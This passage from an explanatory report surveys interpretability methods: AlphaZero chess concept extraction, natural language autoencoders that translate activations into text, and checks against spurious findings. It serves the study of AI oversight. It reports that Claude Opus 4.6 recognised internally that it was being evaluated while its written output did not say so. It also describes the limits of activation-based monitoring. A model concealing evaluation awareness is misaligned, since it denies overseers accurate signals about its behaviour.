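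The researchers kept a concept only if it was both teachable and new. To test whether it was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it chose the stronger version's moves in other positions. They counted a concept as new if activations from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than activations from human games did.

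Four top grandmasters tried puzzles based on concepts extracted from AlphaZero, studied its solutions, and then tried new puzzles. All four improved. The study had so few players and no control group, so practice with this kind of puzzle may explain some of the improvement. Still, AlphaZero trained on no documents, and the players apparently learned something from its weights that they could not have found in a list of sources.

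This is easier in chess because AlphaZero's search identifies which lines of play are better. Most of what a language model does has no comparable check. The method also finds individual concepts and does not show when it has found them all.

A full list would require a nearly complete account of how the model works. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, pursued such an account as its main long-term goal. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that this had proved difficult and that the team was turning to research likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

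In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that people can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image-recognition network were understandable, but after ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of them were easy to interpret. Cammarata presents the general argument as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, abilities depend on many neurons working together, so knowing what each one does would not immediately produce a list of what the model can do.

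Partial readings of a model's activations may be useful sooner. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate activations into sentences. One copy of the model describes the activations in words, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description. Reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction more accurate. AI agents that used this tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed even without seeing the misaligned model's training data.

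Anthropic also used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated when its written output did not mention this. But the training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy, which does not guarantee that they are accurate. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now bases some of its monitoring on tools of this kind, though they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

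Interpretability methods can also find concepts that are not there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Researchers can check for this by running the same method on an untrained copy of the model. Schut and colleagues' teaching test also helps guard against this, because a meaningless direction should not help a weaker player choose better moves.

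The usefulness of each approach depends on whether someone is looking for a fact, a skill or a disposition:

| | Removing documents | Recording reward training | Testing | Reading the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | Works well if the filter catches the sources, but the fact can return through a prompt or tool | Can reveal facts in answer keys and tool outputs | Works well if the tester knows what to ask | May reveal that a fact is present, but cannot list them all |
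| Skill | Can remove useful examples, but nobody has tested whether reward brings the skill back | Shows what the model practised and sometimes its method | Works if someone can set and score the task; early tests can miss skills learned later | Has recovered some new chess concepts |
| Disposition | Weak, and can have side effects | Shows which habits the reward favoured, once someone defines them | Finds expected habits, but easily misses others | Promising, but not yet reliable |
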